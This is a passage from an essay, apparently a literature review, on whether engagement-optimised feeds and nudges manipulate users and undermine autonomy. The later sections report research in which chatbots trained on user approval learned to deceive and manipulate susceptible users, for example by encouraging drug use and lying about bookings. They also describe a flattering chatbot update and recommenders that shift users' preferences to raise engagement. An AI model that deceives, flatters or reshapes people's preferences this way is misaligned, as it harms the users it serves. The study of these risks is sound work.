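But it does not follow that every aim is equally acceptable. A hospital has to treat its patients in some order, but that does not justify treating the richest first. Sunstein thinks it is reasonable to object to particular nudges, lists self-interested choice architects among the field's long-standing concerns, and says that designers can at least aim for neutrality between, for example, political views.

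The argument also covers less than it seems to. A feed needs an order, but it does not need streaks, and a company can send fewer notifications. Something has to happen when a video ends, but the player could stop, which would also be a default and would steer people towards doing something else. A feed does not have to be ranked by predicted engagement either. The company in the Indian experiment showed some of its users random posts instead.

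### Do nudges bypass reasoning?

In 2010, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch published an objection to nudges that applies regardless of whose interests they serve. Collins (2018) quotes their argument at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They accept that nudges leave people's freedom almost untouched, because the alternatives remain available. They are concerned about autonomy, by which they mean people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. When a nudge works by something other than rational persuasion, the resulting action partly reflects the choice architect's tactics.

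Hausman and Welch imagine a government that flashes subliminal messages on television telling people to brush their teeth. This might threaten people's control over their own lives more than a seat belt law does. A driver who resents the law still decides to obey it, while the viewer is unaware of the messages.

They think shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable, and that cooling-off periods can help people choose more rationally. But they distinguish intended influences from unintended ones. Even if a cafeteria's layout would have affected people just as much by accident, deliberate shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another".

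Sunstein argues that nudges preserve human agency, despite critics' fears, because people can still choose differently and always choose within some choice architecture anyway. He adds that nudges vary greatly. Reminders and warnings give people something to reason about, so objections to defaults may not apply to them.

This is a good defence of reminders but not of nudges that depend on inertia. Hausman and Welch already grant that the alternatives remain open, so repeating the point does not answer them. Autoplay is therefore open to their objection. A list of suggested videos is not open to it in the same way, because a person with a broken bicycle who clicks on a suggested repair video is acting for a good reason.

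*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, suggests that nudges may bypass reasoning less often than their critics and supporters assumed. Nudges appear to work about as well when people decide deliberately as when they decide automatically, but their effectiveness does depend on whether people already wanted the option. This is only partly reassuring about feeds, because a system that predicts what each person wants can offer them something they already like every time, even when they also want to go to bed. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the definition used.

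### Dark patterns and sludge

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. Sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want. Neither term covers every nudge that works against the user. Autoplay that is on by default, with a clear switch next to the video, may be a bad nudge for many viewers, but it deceives nobody and is easy to turn off.

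If the company moves the switch to the fourth page of a settings menu, it has added sludge, which makes the default harder to avoid. Labelling the switch "reduce video quality" would create a dark pattern, as would sending a notification that a friend is waiting for a reply when no friend has written. Some designs are both, such as a cancellation process with six screens and a misleading button on each.

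Repetition can also turn an acceptable request into a dark pattern. An app can harmlessly ask once whether someone wants notifications, but researchers call it nagging if the app asks every day after they have refused. Mills connects this with the burden of avoidance, because a system that responds to each refusal with another request can wear people down without lying to them.

Friction becomes sludge when it obstructs what a person is trying to do. A pause after every twenty videos slows people down, but someone who wants to watch less may welcome it. Lawmakers have had to decide which designs to prohibit, and ordinary defaults such as autoplay are among the most disputed.

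### How well do nudges work?

Yeung describes data-driven nudges as "extraordinarily powerful", but does not measure their effects. The evidence on ordinary nudges is a poor basis for that claim.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the main dispute to a 2022 meta-analysis in which Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, close to what researchers conventionally call medium. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't, so an average of published results can be far too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with statistical models that estimate how many results are missing.

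| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Information, such as telling people what others do | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |

The paper's title is easy to misread as a finding that no nudge works. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or assistance. For structural nudges, such as autoplay, and for all nudges combined, the evidence was about equally compatible with an effect and with none. Effects also varied, so some nudges may work even if the average is near zero.

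Replication Index argues that the corrected average is misleading. That average comes from models in which true effects are spread evenly around their average. Since 91% of the effects in the data were positive, an average near zero would then mean that a great many negative results went unpublished. But perhaps most nudges have tiny positive effects and a few have large ones. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

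Evidence that relies less on guesses about missing results suggests that nudges have small positive effects. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a study by DellaVigna and Linos, who obtained every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. In 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who acted as intended by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes to defaults, however, so their result is weak evidence about autoplay. In *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) report an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations in studies with plans registered in advance.

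More recent work has not supported the larger estimates. After correcting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that behavioural interventions without financial incentives effectively mitigate climate change. Defaults have a better record than most nudges, but their effects also vary. Szaszi and colleagues describe one default that had a significant effect in ten of eleven groups of participants, with effects ranging from about 0.2 to 0.9. In a meta-analysis of defaults, 17% of studies found no effect and 3.5% found the opposite of the intended effect.

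The evidence on nudging therefore doesn't prove that feeds are powerful, but it doesn't show that they are weak either. A government may send only one version of a letter, whereas a platform can test many versions of a notification and keep the best. Replication Index calculated from one of the models that the effects of nudges have a standard deviation of 0.5. If their average were zero, a company that tried ten nudges at random and measured them perfectly would find, on average, that the best had an effect of about 0.77. The real gain would be smaller, because ten versions of the same notification would differ far less than ten unrelated nudges, but the company could still find one that worked.

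Experiments on feeds themselves are better evidence. The ranked feed in the 2023 experiment on X had only a small effect on engagement, although even a small increase is valuable to a company with hundreds of millions of users. That result is also an average, so the effect could be much larger for the minority who struggle to stop.

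## Do engagement-optimised feeds manipulate their users?

Whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it works, not on how strong it is. A liar who fools only one person in ten still manipulates that person, and a well-argued pamphlet may persuade thousands without manipulating anyone. The small average effects of nudges and ranked feeds therefore don't show whether feeds manipulate people.

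Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Beyond that, they disagree about what manipulation involves.

Nora lives alone and sleeps badly. Around midnight she comes across a video of a stranger crying about a divorce, and watches it to the end. The app's recommender system records this and shows her something similar the next night. Within a few weeks, her late-night feed is full of breakups, illnesses and funerals. Nora feels worse and goes to bed later, though she tells herself every night that she should stop. All the videos are genuine, and she could close the app at any time. The system recommends them because she keeps watching them at that hour. Nobody at the company picked them for her or knows that she is lonely.

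### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulating people as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Lying is one way to manipulate people, but a manipulator can also play on their desires and emotions without causing false beliefs.

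The vulnerabilities include biases that nearly everybody has, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, and weaknesses particular to one person at one time. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist who advertises only to people who seem to have depression, and only at times of day when they probably feel worst. They would call this manipulative, although they see little wrong with showing a doctor's contact details to people who are looking for a doctor.

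Nora's feed resembles the psychiatrist's adverts. It reaches her when she is tired and lonely, and it works because of that. She can see the videos but not the pattern in her own behaviour that brought them to her. The influence is therefore hidden and exploits a weakness, but nobody set out to find lonely people, so it may not be intentional. On this account, the feed manipulates Nora only if a person intended this influence.

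Susser and colleagues think the main harm of manipulation is to autonomy, because it leads people to pursue ends they have not chosen or to act for reasons that are not really their own. Secretly manipulating a friend into exercising would still do this harm, since the friend would no longer understand their own behaviour, but a large enough benefit might justify the manipulation.

### Induced mistakes

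In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. In Shakespeare's play, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

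Defining manipulation as making someone believe or feel something inappropriate explains trickery better than it explains nagging, which need not make anyone believe or feel anything inappropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Noggle defines manipulation in a 2025 book as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Acting against one's better judgement (akrasia) counts as a mistake. A father who thinks his daughter too young for a phone but buys one to stop her nagging makes this kind of mistake.

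On Noggle's account, the feed manipulates Nora even if she has acquired no false beliefs. If fifty videos of failed marriages leave her convinced that she will always be alone, her despair is far greater than the evidence warrants. She also acts against her better judgement each time she decides to stop and then watches another video.

On Noggle's account, the feed would not be manipulating Nora if she found the videos comforting and thought them worth an hour's sleep, because she would then be making no mistake. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the feed would manipulate people only through the videos they watch after their reflective self would have stopped.

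It is less clear whose standard decides what counts as a mistake. In Noggle's 1996 version, it is the manipulator's own. Iago knows that Othello's jealousy is baseless, but a ranking system does not judge whether despair fits Nora's situation. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which can apply to the feed. Pressure also may not always work through akrasia, since the father might reasonably decide that peace and quiet is worth the price of a phone.

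### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. A person acts manipulatively if they:

- aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method, and
- disregard whether that method reveals to the other person any reasons they have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk originally called this "careless" influence. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that he now calls it the indifference view because "careless" wrongly suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care.

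To apply this definition, one can ask whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. A notification that a friend has replied gives the user a reason to open the app. But if the company sends it only because such messages bring people back, and would send a meaningless one that worked just as well, the notification is manipulative even though it is useful.

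Nora's feed is manipulative by this test too. The company ranks videos by predicted engagement, so the video of the crying stranger would rank just as high whether or not it taught Nora anything about her own life.

However, the same system might choose a repair video in the same way for a cyclist with a broken bicycle. Both recommendations are manipulative on Klenk's account. He accepts that his definition covers a great deal of ordinary commerce, and thinks manipulation is often permissible, as when parents steer young children. So calling Nora's feed manipulative in his sense does not by itself criticise it. If her case is worse than the cyclist's, the reason would have to be her misery and lost sleep.

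The accounts come apart further when the details of the case change.

| | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case as described | Manipulation only if a person's intention lies behind it | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| A label tells Nora exactly why she is seeing these videos | Not manipulation | Manipulation if she still watches against her better judgement | Manipulation |
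| The videos comfort Nora and she is glad she watched them | Manipulation only if a person's intention lies behind it | Not manipulation | Manipulation |

### Is the influence hidden if everyone knows about it?

Most people who use these apps have probably heard that the companies want to keep them watching. This is awkward for Susser and colleagues, who think that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. If they are right, a feed whose purpose is common knowledge should not be manipulative.

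Susser and colleagues argue that a general warning is not enough. To neutralise the influence, Nora would need to know who is trying to influence her, how and why. She knows that the company wants her to keep watching, but not that its system has linked the time of night and the subject of the videos to how long she stays. People also stop noticing a technology once they are used to it. Nora is watching the crying stranger and hardly thinks about why that video came next.

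This answer works in Nora's case, but it may apply too widely. Hardly any user knows why a particular video appeared, and the engineers may not know either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its designers trained it, or even that it is operating. It is unclear which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert. If not knowing why a video appeared is enough, the cyclist's repair video is covert too, and the two cases differ only in that the feed exploits a weakness in Nora's.

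Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes Twitter favours posts that stir people up. She knows the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, yet she still comes away more resentful of the left. In another example, which Klenk takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a worker openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to drink, so that she will lose a promotion to him.

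Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes too much depend on the victim. If seeing through a trick means that no manipulation took place, then whether a salesman's conduct is manipulative depends on how alert the customer is. Governments might then prefer to teach people to spot tricks rather than restrain the people who use them.

Susser and colleagues suspect that apparent cases of open manipulation are usually failed attempts to hide it. This describes a salesman whose flattery is too obvious, but not the worker in Gorin's example, who succeeded without hiding what he was doing.

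Carroll and colleagues suggest another way to keep covertness in the definition of manipulation. When people know about an influence, they are open to persuasion if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. But suppose Nora reads a label explaining her recommendations and still watches against her better judgement. She has not agreed to the influence, yet nobody has coerced her, because she can close the app.

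The label may not help Nora get to bed earlier either, if feeds are like nudges and work just as well when people know about them. It would be strange if the label ended the manipulation without changing her evenings. It seems that secrecy makes manipulation easier and often worse, but is not necessary for it.

### Who is the manipulator?

A ranking model estimates how likely Nora is to watch each video. Neither the model nor anyone at the company intends to upset her. If manipulation has to be intentional, nobody seems to have manipulated her.

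The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, accept that no manipulation took place, or say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. One could also set a lower standard for what the designers must intend. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others by intending to get what they want while being reckless about how they get it. A company that tries to lengthen sessions without ever checking what keeps people there could meet that standard.

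Carroll and colleagues make the problem easier to study by separating four things that definitions of manipulation often combine: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

**Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. To find such incentives, researchers can draw a causal diagram and check whether a path runs from the system's choices, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. In Nora's case, the path might be:

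upsetting video → lower mood → more viewing tomorrow → higher reward

A feed can gain from making Nora sadder only if its training rewards her later viewing. A system rewarded only for her response to the next video gains nothing by making her miserable for the rest of the week, though it can still exploit sadness she already feels. A system trained to maximise her viewing over a month could also gain from making her sadder.

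Carroll and colleagues note that many platforms seemed to be considering long-term measures of engagement, partly to reduce clickbait. They warn that this could allow slower manipulation that is harder to detect. Even a system that optimises only one step ahead may come to manipulate people over longer periods if the company repeatedly adjusts it and keeps the versions that earn the most.

**Intent.** A system may have an incentive without acting on it. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the system behaves as though it were planning how to reach its objective, without assuming that it has a mind. There is no agreed way to measure this, but one approach is to change the effect of an action and see whether the system adapts. If upsetting videos stopped holding Nora's attention and the system soon dropped them, it had not been choosing them by accident. A feed that updates its predictions from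 viewing data would pass this test easily, and so would the one that helped the cyclist. Passing shows that the selection was systematic, but not that the system had the kind of intent a human manipulator has.

**Covertness.** It is hard to find out whether people know how a system is influencing them. They may misunderstand the system, and asking whether it changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

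Whether the feed harmed Nora depends on how she would have fared without it. She might have had a chronological feed, random videos, a competitor's app or no app at all, and the answer may differ for each. If she would have lain awake reading sad news anyway, the feed did her little harm. Comparing her with how she was a month earlier does not help, because people change for many reasons.

Carroll and colleagues conclude only that nobody can rule out manipulation by recommender systems without better definitions and more access to the platforms' systems. They see some evidence of manipulation in the fact that companies have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, which suggests that the systems had learned to favour them. However, competition among the people who write such posts could explain part of the problem.

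The lack of intention matters less once somebody at the company learns that the feed exploits a weakness. Suppose an analyst notices that thousands of people watch distressing videos after midnight and feel worse for it, and managers keep the ranking because it increases viewing. The managers then intend to keep profiting from a weakness they know about, so even Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation would probably apply. Facebook faced a similar choice when staff warned about its 2018 ranking, though that case did not involve targeting lonely people.

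Sometimes there may be no such moment. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk describe a chapter by Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt, who argue that engagement-driven manipulation is emergent, closer to collective action than to one person's plot. In Nora's case, some people film their grief because such videos get views, engineers improve the predictions, and viewers supply the data. This would explain why it is hard to find a guilty individual, but it does not excuse the company, which chose what the system maximises and can change it.

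### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Experiments on chatbots provide more direct evidence that manipulative behaviour can arise without a designer's intent. Carroll and colleagues predicted in 2023 that training language models to win people's approval would give them an incentive to get it by any means, including manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025) by training chatbots on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots learned to please some users in harmful ways, such as encouraging drug use or lying about whether a booking had gone through. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how often this happens to real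 people. A feed also differs from a chatbot in that it mostly selects other people's messages instead of writing its own, but Nora's feed could single her out by the same process, since it too learns which people respond to what.

A milder version of the problem has reached the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. This work helps show how effective such influence is, but not whether it can arise by accident.

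### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The influence was deliberate in the Facebook experiment that Yeung criticised, which ran for a week in January 2012 and covered 689,003 users. Sunstein recounts in *Manipulation* that some users saw fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. Control groups had posts withheld at random. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. They used software to count the emotional words in what users then wrote themselves.

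People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest difference was about 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the size researchers conventionally call small. With so many participants, even an effect this small was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment measured what people wrote, which may differ from what they felt. Someone who has just read about a friend's bad news might hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The result is also an average over ordinary users in a single week, so it is weak evidence of how a feed affects a lonely person who sees upsetting videos every night.

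The effect was small, but the dispute over consent was large, and it went beyond Facebook's reliance on its terms of service. Cornell University, where the academics had worked, did not put the study through a full ethics review, on the grounds that Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal later published a statement of concern that Facebook's methods might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out. The journal acknowledged that, as a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the rules for publicly funded research.

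Defenders of the experiment replied that Facebook changes its feed constantly without asking anyone, and that testing a change is better than making it blindly. This is a fair answer to people who object only to the experiment, but it will not satisfy those who think the everyday ranking is also manipulative.

### How seriously does it wrong each user?

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar accept that automated systems sometimes manipulate people, and agree with Klenk that manipulation can be open. But they doubt that most manipulation by these systems seriously wrongs individuals. In their view, manipulation is worse when it is more likely to succeed and when it leaves people much worse off. Targeted adverts seldom change what any one person does, and spending longer than intended on a screen doesn't usually leave someone much worse off.

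They also argue that attempted manipulation shows less disrespect when it is unlikely to work than when it is almost certain to. Suppose an advertiser tries to manipulate a thousand people and succeeds with one. A failed attempt to wrong someone is generally almost as serious as a successful one. So if the one success were as serious as manipulation that was almost certain to work, the 999 failures would be nearly as serious too, and it is hard to believe that the advertiser has gravely wronged everyone who ignored the advert.

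Benn and Lazar worry more about the effects on whole populations, which they call stochastic manipulation. A message that changes one vote in 500 is unlikely to affect any particular voter, but among ten million voters it changes 20,000 votes. The few people who control such a system therefore have a great deal of power. Benn and Lazar also think the worst manipulation online comes from people, such as those who spread conspiracy theories, and that feeds help them find an audience because their posts are so engaging.

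Their argument is convincing for a single advert but less so for Nora's feed. Even if each attempt to influence her has little chance of success, the feed makes another every night and repeats what has worked. A small average effect is not very reassuring either, because it can hide a large effect on a few users. If one user in a thousand loses an hour's sleep a night and the rest lose none, the average loss is 3.6 seconds.

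## Are desires shaped by a feed still the user's own?

Omar used to watch cooking videos. One evening a clip about strength training appeared in his feed and he watched it to the end, so the recommender system showed him more. A year later he trains five days a week, spends a good part of his wages on equipment and rarely cooks. He is glad about the change. If the system had shown him a chess video that evening, he might be a keen chess player instead.

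A company's software had a large part in Omar's love of lifting, and it picked the videos because he kept watching them. Nobody deceived him, and he has no trouble putting his phone down. But if autonomy means governing one's life by one's own desires and reasons, it matters whether his love of lifting counts as his own.

### Theories of autonomy

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette (a first-order desire) and also want to be rid of the craving (a second-order desire). For Frankfurt, a desire is truly someone's own when they identify with it, meaning that they want it to move them. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) quotes a passage in which Frankfurt calls an addict who hates the addiction a "passive bystander to the forces that move him".

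On this account, Omar's love of lifting is his own, wherever it came from, because he wants it to motivate him. It would not be his own if he wished he still cared about cooking instead.

However, a feed can produce the approval along with the desire. Suppose half the clips Omar watched showed men explaining that lifting had given their lives meaning, and he approves of his new interest partly because of them. Asking whether he also approves of his approval doesn't help, because the feed could have produced that too. Frankfurt later argued that no further approval is needed once someone commits to a desire wholeheartedly, but this does not explain why the commitment would make the desire their own if a feed produced it.

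Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, agree that accounts like Frankfurt's have trouble with manipulation. They add that Frankfurt may have to call even the unwilling addict autonomous, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this addict is a "passive bystander". The willing addict, who is happy to be addicted, is a harder case for Frankfurt.

Gerald Dworkin's early account, from the 1970s, added the condition that people must have come to identify with a desire without being subject to influences, such as deception, that undermine their ability to reflect. On this account, Omar's love of lifting is his own if the clips left that ability intact. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin instead defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires, and to accept them or try to change them in the light of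 one's values. Omar could keep that capacity even though a feed gave him the interest, but he would lose it if years of scrolling left him unable to question what he wanted.

In John Christman's historical account, published in 1991, whether a desire is someone's own depends on how it arose. Roughly, it is their own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. They must also be able to reflect on that process reasonably rationally and without deceiving themselves. Applying this to Omar would mean showing him which clips he saw, why the system chose them and what the company earned. His desire to go to the gym would be his own unless this history appalled him and he would have stopped the process at the time. In practice nobody could give him the full history, because even the engineers do not know exactly why the system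 chose each clip.

Other philosophers, including John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, ask whether people respond to good reasons. Omar would pass this test if he cut back after a doctor warned him about his shoulder, but not if he followed advice in the next video to train through the injury.

Catriona Mackenzie, Natalie Stoljar and Marina Oshana have developed relational accounts, on which autonomy depends on people's circumstances as well as their minds. On some versions, autonomous people need real options and real power over their own lives. Omar's autonomy would then depend partly on whether he could easily find other interests without the app and whether he had any say in what it showed him, however content he was.

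### How a system can gain by changing people

A system trained to maximise Nora's viewing over a month could increase it by making her sadder. Similarly, a system that plans ahead can sometimes increase Omar's engagement by changing what he likes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why changing tastes can have this effect. A platform may have more material for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones.

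Suppose Omar would watch 60% of the cooking videos in his feed but only 40% of the lifting videos. After seeing ten lifting videos, though, he would become an enthusiast and watch 90% of them. Over ten videos, cooking wins by six views to four. Over fifty, lifting wins by 40 to 30:

- cooking: 50 × 0.6 = 30
- lifting: (10 × 0.4) + (40 × 0.9) = 40

A system that optimises only for the next video will keep showing Omar cooking. One that plans over fifty videos will start showing him lifting at once, even though he would rather watch cooking. It only has to learn that this sequence produces more viewing, and it needs no concept of changing his tastes. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

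### Preference shifts in simulation

Carroll and colleagues wanted companies to be able to estimate such shifts before releasing a system. Their model represents a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, and engagement is high when the user's list matches the item's. The user sees a selection of items and tends to choose those that match best. The user's preferences then change slightly in response to what the system offered.

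A real company can see what people chose but not what they wanted. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to infer users' preferences from their choices and predict how a new system would change those preferences. They trained it on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. On another 2,500 histories, it inferred preferences almost as well as a method that knew the simulation's true rules.

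They also needed something to compare the changes with, since people's tastes change anyway. The ideal comparison would be the tastes a user would develop by choosing freely from everything available. Nobody has such data, so they used the tastes the same user would develop if the recommendations were random, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

To penalise a system for changing people, they scored each item by how much three versions of the user would like it:

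score = engagement from the user as they are now + engagement from the user as they began + engagement from the user as random recommendations would have left them

A feed that has moved Omar from cooking to weightlifting scores well when judged by his present desires, but badly when judged by the desires he would have had without it. The table shows the results for three systems.

| System | User as they are now | User as they began | User after random recommendations |
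|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead produced the most engagement and made users' tastes converge. Judged by their original tastes, what users now watched was worthless. The system that considered only the next choice shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but engagement was about 30% lower than planning ahead had achieved without it. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that earns its money from views might disagree.

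All of these results come from simulation. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a system would gain by giving people those tastes, and they assumed that people drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold. The experiment shows that the incentive can lead a system to change its users, but it doesn't show that any real feed does so. The penalised system did well partly because the researchers trained it on the same three measures they used to judge it.

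Even with real users, the comparison would not settle the moral question. Random recommendations reflect whatever people upload, so the tastes they produce are not neutral or necessarily good. A feed that gave someone a love of the piano could be penalised as heavily as one that gave them a gambling habit. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will penalise some harmless changes, and intend it as a cautious warning that a system needs a closer look. The measure does not show whether users would object if they knew how their tastes had changed, which is what matters to Christman.

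### Evidence from real users

White cites this work as evidence that recommender systems often succeed in changing people's values, but showing that takes an experiment on real people. The 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest. Among users of the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, but their party loyalties did not detectably change.

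Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts they discovered through the ranked feed. If so, someone who regrets the feed's influence cannot undo it just by switching off the ranking.

These were opinions about current events, though, not tastes in videos, and the experiment does not show that X's system gained anything by changing them. A changed opinion can also still be the user's own, since someone who accepts a sound argument in a post has responded to a reason.

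A change in what people watch does not prove that their desires have changed. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, reports a large field experiment in which a short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo suggests that the campaign revealed a strong existing demand for the content it promoted, and that the recommender system learned from this and changed what it showed people.

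On that explanation, the system changed while its users may have wanted much the same things throughout. Omar, too, may always have been someone who would love lifting, and the feed may have revealed his desire rather than created it. To tell which happened, researchers would have to measure what people want before and after using the feed, without relying on what they click.

### Authenticity and self-knowledge

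If feeds can uncover desires that people already had, they might help people to be themselves. Brown argues that feeds both help and hinder authenticity, which on this view has at least two parts. One is acting on desires one endorses, which Brown calls volitional alignment. The other is understanding oneself well enough to know what those desires are or to form good ones.

Feeds hinder volitional alignment because they learn from behaviour that reveals little about what people endorse. A system records the same twelve seconds of viewing whether someone enjoyed a video or stopped scrolling to talk to their spouse. Some behaviour, such as liking a post, is more revealing than viewing time, so Brown's conclusion that current recommender systems foster misalignment "by design" is too sweeping.

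Feeds can help people understand themselves. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who defer to an algorithm about what they think or feel are giving up the task of making up their own minds. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted a question that House answered herself, rather than simply deferring to them.

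People risk misreading their recommendations. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. The system chose them mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population, but Farah decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her conservative relatives. She is trying to overcome a side of herself that does not exist, and an accurate explanation of the recommendations could have prevented this.

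Bonicalzi and colleagues describe how recommender systems can gradually change the way people see themselves. The systems sort people into categories and keep showing them material to match, so a category that meant little to someone can become part of their self-image. But people are also poor judges of their own tastes, and Bonicalzi and colleagues accept that a system's picture of those tastes may sometimes be more accurate.

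Giving users more control would help them see what they endorse, but it might also prevent discoveries. Brown points out that House would probably never have asked for the playlist.

### Attention as a moral skill

A feed might also affect people's ability to notice what matters, whatever it does to their desires. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, argue that paying attention well is a moral skill. A babysitter who stares at a phone all evening has been negligent even if the child sleeps the whole time. Schuster and Lazar think attention can be better or worse in its object, its degree, its kind and the reasons for it. A swimmer who sees a child struggling in the water but is too absorbed in lap times to react quickly pays too little attention to the right thing. A swimmer who helps only for fear of being sued pays attention for the wrong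 reason.

Like bicycle repair, this skill has standards, takes practice and depends on tools. Tools can also weaken a skill, as when people who always drive automatics get worse at changing gear. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement may put celebrity gossip above a depressed friend's posts about her divorce. Schuster and Lazar would still worry if the feed reliably put the friend first, because someone who thinks of her only when her posts appear is not being a good friend. People also tend to stop supervising machines that work well, as some drivers of partly automated cars have done with fatal results.

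They also argue that feeds exploit people's moral reactions, because posts that provoke strong moral feelings attract engagement whether or not the subject deserves those feelings. In the Bluesky experiment, ranking by predicted engagement increased moral outrage, which supports this argument.

The claim that feeds weaken people's skill at noticing others' needs has less support. Schuster and Lazar admit that their evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from other automated tasks. Noticing that a friend is unhappy is not much like an automated task such as changing gear, and people get plenty of practice at it away from their phones. A better test would give people different feeds for several months and compare how well they notice others' needs offline.

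As a remedy, they propose an "attention guardian", an assistant built on a large language model. It would ask users what they care about, read posts on their behalf and explain its choices. For example, it might show a culture-war post to someone who usually prefers to avoid such posts, because this one concerned an important referendum. Users would probably pay by subscription, so the provider would have less reason to keep them scrolling.

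Schuster and Lazar think such an assistant would not be prone to manipulating people's preferences, since it would learn their values by talking to them and not from their behaviour. The later experiments count against this, because chatbots trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate susceptible users in conversation. The argument about complacency also seems to apply to the assistant, since people would presumably stop checking it too if it worked well. Schuster and Lazar expect that discussing reasons with the assistant would keep people involved, but acknowledge that users may not want to spend the time.

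### Value collapse

White rejects the popular idea that platforms control people by seizing their attention. White thinks this "control argument" relies on an outdated division between attention that people direct and attention that their surroundings capture. Past rewards, moods and motives also guide people's attention, and people can learn to ignore distractions. For example, people clicked on the first banner adverts 44% of the time in 1994, but they now click on banner adverts less than 1% of the time.

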